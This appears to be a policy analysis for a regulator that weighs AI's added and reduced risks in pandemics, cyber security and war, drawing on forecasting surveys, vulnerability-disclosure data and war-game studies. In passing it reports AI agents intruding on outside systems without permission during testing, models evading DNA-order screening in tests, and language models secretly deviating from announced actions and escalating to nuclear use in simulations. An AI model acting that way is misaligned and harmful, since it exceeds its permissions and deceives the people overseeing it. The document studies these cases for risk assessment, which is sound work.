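The regulator has to rely on forecasts to infer the probability of an epidemic from laboratory skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The respondents estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

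| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Mythos 5 has since scored 0.56 on the test, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts.

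Someone told to imagine AI reaching a level years ahead of schedule will probably also imagine faster progress in everything else AI does. The 1.5% may therefore be an estimate for a world with much more dangerous AI than the test alone would imply, so the risk now is not necessarily 1.5%.

A second survey supports this reading. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after o3 had already matched the virologists. Their median estimate of the risk in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the panels differed and the second question also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. But if these forecasters had thought the test result multiplied the risk by five, their estimate should have been higher.

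Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the results of the laboratory trial before anyone knew them.

| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate predictions. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, the panel's median estimate would be 0.7%.

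These forecasters made the same kind of mistake as optimistic developers when they overestimated how much a capable model would change what people could do in a laboratory. The regulator therefore has some reason to lower the 1.5% forecast, but one trial of mid-2025 models is not enough to determine by how much.

The median is modest, but the panelists disagreed widely. In the second survey's first round, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used an earlier tournament of 170 forecasters to estimate the danger of biological catastrophe. It also reports substantial disagreement, in this case between experts and superforecasters, but still considers those forecasts probably the best in existence.

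### From detection to delivery

To protect people from a pandemic, AI would have to help doctors notice an outbreak, find a vaccine or drug, test it, make enough of it and get it to people. Evidence of progress is strongest for designing vaccines and drugs.

**Detection.** In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke reported that PandemicLLM, a language model they had adapted, predicted trends in American Covid-19 hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead better than existing methods. They tested it on past data about a known disease. Detecting a new disease is a different task, and the evidence on it is older. At the end of December 2019, software from the Canadian company BlueDot picked up reports of unusual pneumonia in Wuhan. ProMED, an email service edited by human specialists, circulated the news at about the same time. Most Western governments did not impose strict measures until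 March, so a slightly earlier alert would probably have changed little.

**Vaccine and drug design.** Gavi's *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* describes a vaccine from the University of Cambridge as the first designed entirely by AI to be tested in people. The News International's *Study reveals AI bird flu vaccine beats stockpiled jab* reports that a bird flu vaccine from Cambridge protected every mouse and ferret against a mix of variants, while only about half survived with the type of vaccine that many governments stockpile. Laboratories in Canada and Italy confirmed the results.

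The bird flu vaccine has not yet reached human trials. A coronavirus vaccine made by the same method has shown safety in people, but a vaccine can be safe without preventing disease.

AI-designed drugs have gone a little further in another field. In 2025 the drug company Insilico Medicine and its partners published a placebo-controlled trial of rentosertib, which they had designed with AI to treat scarring of the lungs. Among 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on placebo lost some. The trial shows that AI can help produce a promising drug, but not that it can do so during an outbreak.

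**Trials.** Design was already the fastest part of making a Covid-19 vaccine, and an AI that did it instantly would have saved Moderna two days out of 342. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, Moderna and American government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days later, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

AI might shorten trials indirectly by suggesting vaccine candidates that are less likely to fail, or by helping researchers recruit volunteers. Researchers still have to wait for the volunteers' immune systems to respond, and for enough people in the trial to catch the disease to show whether the vaccine works.

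**Manufacture.** Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. After testing more than 36,000 mixtures, they cut the cost of the ingredients for a standard protein by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. The experiment covered only one protein, and people still had to keep the laboratory running. It also did not test the other things a vaccine manufacturer needs, such as a factory, trained staff and a regulator's approval.

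At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorisations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. The causes included hoarding by rich countries and a lack of money, refrigerators and health workers. Better vaccine design could help if it produced doses that stay effective in warm conditions, but sharing those doses would still depend on government decisions that AI alone does not change.

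AI may even make delivery harder. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that a pandemic response depends on public trust, and that the systems that choose what people see on social media help spread false claims about vaccines. They describe this as a possible path to catastrophe but do not measure how many people refuse a vaccine as a result.

The best case for AI in this chain is that it could help scientists design a vaccine that works against many strains. Health services could test and store such a vaccine before a pandemic begins, so the benefit would not depend on a fast response. The Cambridge bird flu vaccine is an attempt to do this. It will reduce the danger only if it works in people, governments pay for it, and the next pandemic comes from a virus it covers.

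### Screening orders for DNA

Companies make DNA and RNA to order for laboratories. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Someone who designs a dangerous virus on a computer may still need to order its DNA or RNA, so screening can stop them whether or not AI helped with the design.

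AI can also make screening less reliable. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned with AI could evade the screening software in computer tests. They did not show that the proteins would be dangerous, and the companies issued fixes before the paper appeared. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could evade screening, the model partly succeeded for two of ten pathogens, which fell short of the company's lower threshold for concern of all ten.

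The law on DNA screening is still incomplete. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the American policy applies only to federally funded science and that Congress would have to extend it further. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reports that from 13 October American screeners must look for sequences with dangerous functions as well as those that resemble a listed pathogen. As of 2 October, the government had not issued the promised guidance. Britain is considering its own law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

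National rules leave a further gap, because a customer can order from another country. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers and warns that one poorly regulated company could defeat the system for everyone. Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if the United States requires screening for access to its market, foreign suppliers may adopt it without a treaty.

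The 0.4% forecast assumed that major economies had made screening compulsory, that developers had made their models hard to trick into giving dangerous help, and that the public could not download and alter the most advanced models. Governments have not yet met the first condition, so a regulator who uses 0.4% as the present risk is counting protection that is not yet in place.

### Defence against a danger that AI has raised

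In the forecasts for influenza, the median expert expects the annual risk to rise from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make the virus, then fall to 0.4% with safeguards and screening. The risk would still be 0.1 percentage points higher than before. A developer that claimed its safeguards and its support for screening had removed 0.85 percentage points of risk a year would be leaving out the larger increase that AI caused.

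That figure is correct only for the second step. Without AI the risk would have been 0.3%, and with AI and all the defences it is 0.4%, so people are slightly worse off. The regulator can record the defences as a benefit or as a reduction in the added risk, but not both.

| Method | Added risk (points) | Benefit credited (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the added risk before the defences | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.1 |
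| Count the added risk after the defences | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Count the defences twice (the error) | 0.1 | 0.85 | −0.75 |

The mistake is clear because the benefits cannot exceed the background risk. That risk is only 0.3 points, so no defence can make people 0.75 points safer than they would have been without AI.

The error is harder to see when the danger and the defence come from different companies or arrive years apart. For example, the repair to the screening software closed a gap that AI had opened, so it restored some earlier protection instead of adding to it. A new vaccine that would also work against natural influenza counts as a benefit, but only to the extent that it does more than cancel the extra danger.

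A developer can fairly claim the 0.85 points only if other companies have already released models that raise the risk to 1.25%, and nothing the regulator decides will withdraw them. In that case, a new model that helped bring the risk down to 0.4% would make people safer than they would be without it, though AI as a whole would still have added 0.1 points. The developer also has to show that its own model is responsible for the reduction. Safeguards on that model don't stop someone who uses a rival's, and screening doesn't need a new general model.

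### Protection without the release

Several other defences, such as air filters and stockpiles of masks, drugs and vaccines, can also be provided without releasing a powerful general model. Unlike any vaccine, filters and masks can work against an airborne disease nobody has identified.

The regulator should scrutinise all of these defences, however simple, as closely as the claims for AI. Filters can remove viruses from the air of a room, but a 2023 review by Julii Brainard and colleagues at the University of East Anglia found no strong evidence that treating the air reduces respiratory infections in everyday settings. The weak results for stockpiled bird flu vaccine in the Cambridge animal tests show that a stockpile can also be out of date.

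Specialised biology models are the closest substitute for a general model. The Cambridge team's system searched for features shared by known bird flu viruses, a much narrower task than a general model's. If a team can design good vaccines with a specialised model, most of AI's benefit to vaccine design does not depend on releasing a system like Mythos 5.

A specialised model can still be dangerous. In August 2026 *Science* published work from Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI designed 16 working viruses. They infect only bacteria and might lead to new treatments, but the study shows that AI can now help design a complete virus. The regulator has to estimate the added risk of a specialised alternative as well as its benefit.

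Restricting access is another way to separate AI's benefits from its risks. Anthropic's public version passes many biology questions to an older model, while vetted researchers can apply to use the full abilities of Mythos 5. Most of the benefit for vaccine research should therefore come from the restricted programme rather than the public release. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, given only general instructions, trained a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science*, but the company had not yet published the results when it made the claim. Some danger remains even with restricted access, since Anthropic thinks a determined and well-funded state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model.

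### The net change

The table sets the evidence for both sides on the five-grade scale.

| Grade | Added risk | Protective benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Argued possibility | False claims spread by AI lead people to refuse vaccines | AI helps governments respond faster to outbreaks |
| 2. Forecast | The annual risk of a human-caused epidemic rises from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matches top virologists | Neither survey asked how much AI would reduce the danger from natural epidemics |
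| 3. Laboratory result | With Mythos 5, generalists plan as well as specialists | An AI-designed vaccine protects mice and ferrets from bird flu |
| 4. Controlled trial or field measurement | Beginners with AI finish the core laboratory tasks no more often than others | An AI-designed coronavirus vaccine is safe in people, with protection still unproven |
| 5. Measured effect on the outcome | None | None |

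The evidence that AI adds risk and the evidence that it protects people are of similar quality. The best trial of added risk found no clear effect, and the best human trial of an AI-designed vaccine has not shown that the vaccine prevents disease. To calculate a net change in risk, the regulator has to combine forecasts with assumed numbers.

Suppose she is deciding whether to allow the release of a general model with strong biological abilities. She uses the annual probability of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, because that is close to what both surveys measured.

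| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Background risk, human-caused epidemics | 0.3 points | Median expert in the first survey |
| Background risk, natural epidemics | 3 points | **Assumed**, from the influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 |
| Added risk, low | 0.1 points | First survey, with safeguards and screening (0.4 − 0.3) |
| Added risk, middle | 0.4 points | Second survey, if a trial finds a fivefold uplift (0.7 − 0.3) |
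| Added risk, high | 1.2 points | First survey, if AI matches top virologists (1.5 − 0.3) |
| Share of all epidemic danger that AI removes | 10%, 3% or 0% | **Assumed** |

She also assumes that one model's release causes all the added risk, and that the forecasters had not already accounted for AI's protection. The largest share, 10%, is generous for this outcome. Covid-19 had killed 100,000 people by 10 April 2020, long before anyone could have finished a vaccine trial. To keep an epidemic below 100,000 deaths, AI would have to help people contain it early or have a vaccine ready beforehand.

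To avoid the accounting error, she compares the total risk with the release to the total risk without it. If *B* is the background risk, *A* the added risk and *s* the share that AI removes, then:

Net change = (*B* + *A*) × (1 − *s*) − *B*

| Case | Added risk (points) | Share removed (assumed) | Net change, all epidemics (points) | Net change, human-caused only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.1 | 10% | −0.24 | +0.06 |
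| Middle | 0.4 | 3% | +0.29 | +0.38 |
| Unfavourable | 1.2 | 0% | +1.2 | +1.2 |

The net change for all epidemics runs from −0.24 to +1.2 points a year. The actual change could fall outside this range, since many forecasters gave figures well outside the medians. The release makes people safer only in the favourable case, and even that gain disappears if they could get about three-quarters of the protection without it.

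The favourable result also depends on counting natural epidemics, which are far more common than human-caused ones at this level of severity. The last column is a better guide to catastrophes that threaten civilisation, since Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at more than 300 times that from natural ones. There, AI would have to remove 25% of the danger to offset even the low figure for added risk, and 80% to offset the high one.

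Most of the range's width comes from the added risk, which varies by 1.1 points between the cases. The assumed protection accounts for only about 0.3 points. The regulator would therefore probably learn more from repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models and enough participants to detect a doubling than from another successful vaccine design.

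## Cyber security

Cyberattacks happen every day, so a regulator can check claims about both the danger and the protection AI brings within months, whereas catastrophic pandemics are too rare for anyone to tell within a few years whether AI has made them less likely. In 2026, AI developers counted the software flaws their models had found, some maintainers of that software published their own assessments, and a British government institute tested how well the same models could attack a network.

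### From flaws found to patches installed

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. After someone finds one, the software's maintainers still have to confirm the flaw and write and release a correction (a *patch*), and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*, OpenAI accepts that "vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone".

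In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, and that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, the company gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix it before attackers had similar models (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives the results of its own scanning up to 2 November on a public dashboard.

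| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms judged it real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |
| Users installed the patch | No count |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without outside review, so not every row is a subset of the row above. A reply does not mean the maintainers agreed.

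Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%, by 22 May. Since then, the share patched has doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes beside its dashboard. The regulator should ask Anthropic to explain the gap between 217 and 629 before relying on either number. VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings and calls the result a staggering failure. That comparison is too harsh, since maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The 217 fixes would be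 about 4% of the 5,087 reports.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, have published their assessment of every vulnerability report they received from Anthropic's free scanning service. According to Stenberg in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the project received 45 reports in one email in November. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the weakness it described.

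Stenberg, who leads the project, still considers the reports high quality, but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Eleven of the bugs remained unfixed when he wrote. The 11% confirmation rate and the security firms' 94% measure different things. The firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it or already know about it. The curl project has also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and its code has had far more scrutiny than most. The regulator should not treat 6,009 as a count of dangers, though she cannot apply the 11% rate to every project.

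Companies that own their code can often repair it faster than volunteers can. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Across the wider project, patching has lagged behind discovery. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the figures came from 33 organisations and that developers had so far released about 9,300 patches, or roughly one for every 14 vulnerabilities, although one patch can repair several.

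Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher, because most partners did not answer the survey. But organisations that found many flaws may have been more likely to answer, so multiplying their results could overstate the total.

OpenAI runs a similar set of defensive programmes called Daybreak. Its scanning tool examined more than 30,000 codebases between March and June 2026. OpenAI says that human reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and that its software classed over 500,000 as fixed. The first figure is more reliable because people made the judgement. But both are the company's own counts, and a "finding" may be as minor as most of those sent to curl.

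None of these figures measures how many computers now run the repaired software. Anthropic itself warns that a released patch may not have been widely installed.

### How much credit the programmes deserve

Some of these repairs would have happened anyway. VulnCheck found about 1,650 duplicates among Anthropic's findings, and in September it identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Stenberg thinks other people with AI tools would probably have found the flaws in curl. In such cases the benefit is an earlier repair, which may matter a great deal if attackers were about to find the same flaw, but very little otherwise.

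Weaker models can also provide some of the protection. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers used the less capable Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had with the older Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. This suggests that stronger models still add something, though Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

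Restricted access provides much of the benefit without the danger of a public release. A developer can therefore cite Glasswing's patches as a reason to build such a model and share it with defenders, but not to give it to everyone. Many of the patches also fix flaws that became more dangerous because AI can find them, so, as with DNA screening, the regulator must not count those repairs twice.

### How well the models attack

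The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

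A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three of ten. With so few attempts, two equally good models could differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed, in three of ten attempts, a second simulated network that the earlier version had failed to complete, so the improvement is probably real.

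AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Vetted teams can now use a later model, Mythos 5.1, so the spring results may understate what the best models can do.

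These are laboratory results, and the simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. The model started with access to the network, no defenders tried to stop it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but cannot say whether it would succeed against good defences. It plans to add active defenders to later tests.

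OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents they were testing had reached outside organisations' systems without permission. The incidents show that such agents can cause real intrusions, but not how often they would do so or how much criminals gain from the models available to them. Limiting a model to trusted customers reduces misuse but does not eliminate the added risk, since these intrusions happened while the developers themselves were running the agents.

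### Do attackers gain first?

Many people in the industry expect AI to help attackers before it helps defenders, because attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders have to wait for a patch and install it. Later, developers should be able to find most flaws before release, leaving attackers less to exploit. Anthropic expects software to become much safer eventually but warns of new risks in the meantime. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also warns that defenders have limited time to prepare.

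The argument assumes that attackers act faster than defenders can patch. Suppose maintainers learn today of a flaw that, without AI, perhaps nobody would have found for years. They release a patch in 14 days. A software company installs it on day 21, but a hospital takes until day 214. If attackers discover the flaw on day 60, the company is safe and the hospital is exposed for 154 days. Attackers can also find the flaw by studying the patch. If that takes them three days, they can strike from day 17, and the hospital is exposed for 197 days.

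The 14 days in this example match Anthropic's average in May for patching a serious flaw. That average presumably leaves out the large majority of flaws, which were still waiting for a patch. Several maintainers had also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Some projects can move quickly when they need to. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl would bring a release forward by a few weeks because of one significant flaw.

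Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because other models increasingly find the same flaws. The shorter deadline pushes maintainers to patch faster, but if they miss it, attackers can read about a flaw that has no patch.

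The length of the dangerous period also depends on old systems that are hard to patch. A hospital may be slow to patch because a manufacturer no longer updates its scanner, or because staff cannot switch a machine off. Anthropic expects patches for critical infrastructure to take longer than 30 days and will agree on separate timetables for them. The dangerous period could be short if old equipment is rare or cut off from the internet. But if hospitals and power companies depend on it for decades, faster patching elsewhere will not protect them.

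The third assumption concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot withdraw such a model or stop people from removing its safeguards. The head start that restricted access gives defenders therefore lasts only until an open-weight model, or a badly protected commercial one, can do the same work. AISI could measure that head start by running its 32-step test on each new open-weight model. The attackers-first argument would be weaker if the head start lasted several years and stronger if it lasted a few months.

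Most people can end up worse off despite a good defensive programme if too few of them benefit from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of organisations suffer a serious breach each year. AI-assisted attackers raise this to 14%, and AI-assisted defence lowers it to 9% for organisations that have it. The risk falls by one percentage point for those organisations and rises by four for the rest. Defensive AI would have to reach 80% of organisations before the average breach rate returned to 10%. Patches to shared software also help people outside the programme, but only if they install them.

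The regulator would have good reason to reject the attackers-first argument if most users installed patches before attackers exploited the flaws, and if breaches did not rise as capable models spread. VulnCheck has some early evidence for this. It tracked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found that attackers had exploited only two. But defenders found these flaws first, so the result is weak evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI and keep secret.

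### Measuring breaches

Patch counts are field measurements, but they measure only an intermediate step towards preventing attacks, so the claim that these programmes prevent attacks is still a forecast on the five-grade scale. It could reach the highest grade fairly soon, because breaches happen often enough to be counted.

Developers already admit organisations to their programmes in batches. For example, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in June. If more qualified organisations apply than a developer can admit at once, the developer could draw lots to decide which to admit first. An independent body could then compare breaches over the following year between the organisations admitted first and those still waiting.

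With the invented rates of 14% and 9%, a trial with 200 organisations in each group would have only about a 35% chance of detecting the difference. With 1,000 in each, the chance would be about 94%, so a large enough trial could give an answer within a year.

The comparison would have weaknesses. Organisations in the second group would benefit from patches that the first group helped to create, which would make the programme look less useful than it is. Attackers might also switch from the first group to the second, which would make it look more useful. Organisations with better tools may notice breaches that others miss, so the independent body would have to look for breaches in the same way in both groups.

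Such a trial would also measure only the value of defensive access in a world where attackers already have AI. To estimate AI's overall net effect, the regulator would need to know how much AI had raised the breach rate before the trial. She could compare current rates with those from before 2026, but other causes, such as a war or a new kind of fraud, could have changed them too.

### From breaches to extinction

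A large fall in breaches would be strong evidence that AI helps prevent theft, fraud and disrupted services, but it would not show that AI had lowered the risk of human extinction. Ord's table of existential risks has no separate entry for cyber attacks, and victims would survive nearly all the breaches in a one-year trial.

The worst attacks may also come from people other than ordinary criminals. A government preparing to disable an enemy's power grid can save a few undiscovered flaws for years, and needs only one of them to work. A defensive programme could prevent thousands of ordinary crimes without finding the flaw that government uses. For the same reason, a rise in ordinary crime would be weak evidence that AI had made extinction more likely.

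A cyber attack could contribute to extinction by, for example, disrupting the control of nuclear weapons or helping an AI system escape human control. The regulator would need evidence for each step that would have to follow, such as commanders launching missiles after a false warning. She should then include the effect in her estimate for nuclear war or AI, because a separate entry for cyber attacks would count the same deaths twice.

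## War

The developer in the running example expects its model to reduce the risk of war by one percentage point over twenty years. Bostrom similarly says superintelligence could "help coordinate efforts to avoid war", but he does not explain how. For pandemics, the regulator could follow the steps from a vaccine design to a vaccinated public. To trace how AI could prevent a war, she first needs an account of why states fight.

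### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asks why states go to war at all. War destroys lives and property, so two states could both do better by agreeing in advance on a division of what they dispute that reflects their strength.

Suppose two states, North and South, dispute territory worth 100 to each. North would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. North can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and South can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives North between 50 and 70 is better than war for both. The range of acceptable deals is 20 wide, which equals the combined cost of fighting.

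Fearon finds two main reasons why rational leaders might still miss such a deal. They may have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, or they may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement. He finds a third reason, that the two sides cannot divide what they want, less convincing. AI could ease or worsen each of these problems.

### Private information

South may have a secret weapon that cuts North's chance of winning to 35%. If it does, South expects 65 − 10 = 55 from a war, while North, unaware of the weapon, still insists on at least 50. Their demands add up to 105 out of 100, so they fight. South cannot convince North just by saying it is strong, because a weak state would say the same. South could prove its strength by showing the weapon, but North could then prepare against it.

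AI could help by giving leaders better forecasts of how a war would go. Powell (2006) explains that when a state is unsure of its opponent, a larger offer is more likely to avoid war but gives more away. With a better estimate of the opponent's strength, the state is less likely to offer too little.

Forecasting the start of a war is a different and difficult task. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used machine learning on about four million newspaper articles to predict armed conflict. They call predicting violence in countries that have been at peace a "hard problem" because violence so rarely breaks out there. An accurate warning can prevent a war only if somebody acts on it.

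AI could also leave leaders knowing less about each other. Satellite images can show how many tanks an army has, but not how good its software is. AI could also give commanders less time to find out whether an alarming troop movement is an attack, an exercise or a mistake before they have to respond.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

States can also fail to make peace even when they agree about who is stronger. Suppose South is about to gain a large military advantage from AI, which will reduce North's chance of winning from 60% to 20%. North can expect 50 from fighting today but only 10 from fighting later. South may promise to leave North with 50, but once it is stronger it can demand most of that back, and no court can stop it. Unless South can concede enough now to make up for North's later loss, North does better to attack before South grows stronger.

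*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay applying Fearon's account to AI, argues that this problem creates a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash describe when a state might attack to gain AI's advantages or deny them to a rival. According to the newsletter Import AI, much depends on leaders' beliefs about how powerful AI will be. A developer that tells governments its next model will decide the balance of power may therefore make war more likely, even if the model turns out to be ordinary.

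AI might also increase the advantage of striking first, for example by helping each side find the other's missile launchers and submarines. In Fearon's model, a peaceful deal is possible only if:

*f* − *s* ≤ combined cost of war

Here *f* is North's chance of winning if it attacks first, and *s* is North's chance of winning if South attacks first. If war would cause combined losses of 20, a deal exists when *f* is 65% and *s* is 55%. If AI moves them to 75% and 45%, North wants at least 65 and South at least 45, which together exceed the 100 available to divide. Nuclear retaliation makes war so destructive that the gap between *f* and *s* would normally have to be enormous to rule out a deal. But an attacker that could destroy nearly all of its enemy's weapons would also face much smaller losses.

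AI could make some promises more credible by checking whether states keep them. Software can already search satellite images for new missile sites faster than human analysts, so a state that cheats on an arms treaty might be caught before it gains much. Verification helps when states fear secret violations, but it does not help North in the example, because South can become stronger without breaking any agreement and then openly demand a new one.

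Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter an AI race by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to a peace that depends on great powers threatening to attack each other, and recommends mutual restraint and reassurance instead. Such threats might slow the race, but they might also start the war they were meant to prevent. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which shows that states will attack data centres during a conflict, but not that AI will cause a conflict.

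### Stakes that are hard to divide

Two states may both want something that is hard to divide, such as a holy city or a throne. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or land. Powell argues that such disputes are commitment problems. The states could draw lots for the city, which would be less destructive than fighting, but the loser might refuse to hand it over.

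An AI mediator could search for combinations of land, money and shared access that human negotiators have missed. But AI could also create a prize that nobody can share. If leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence will control the future, they may see second place as total defeat and find no compensation large enough.

Fearon's account covers only rational leaders who bear the costs of war. *The puzzle of war*, an introduction for non-specialists, also covers leaders who misjudge their interests, political systems that reward bad decisions, and people who value victory or revenge above peace. An AI adviser might restrain an angry president, but it might also help him plan a more effective attack.

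### Language models in simulated crises

In an early study of how language models behave as national leaders, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. The copies could choose among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models ten times in each of three situations, one of which began without conflict.

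None of the models significantly reduced tensions over the two weeks in any of the situations. Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of actions for the four models with safety training, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. The share was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without that training. These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept.

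A later experiment shows how much the instructions matter. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the peaceful starting situation with a small model, Mistral-7B. Telling the model to think about ways to reduce tension before acting lowered its average escalation score by 57%. Making its answers less random lowered the score by up to 48%. Tensions still rose during the game, but more slowly.

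Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model in ten games per condition, which is thin support for that conclusion. Their result also depends on the instructions the model is given, and a government that wants to intimidate its neighbour can write opposite ones.

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

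| Share of its games in which the model… | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The list of actions included eight concessions, from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

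The rules partly explain this. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game, so escalating could help a model win. A random accident could also push a nuclear action to a higher level. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from such accidents after the model had chosen a less extreme action. Gemini started the only deliberate all-out war.

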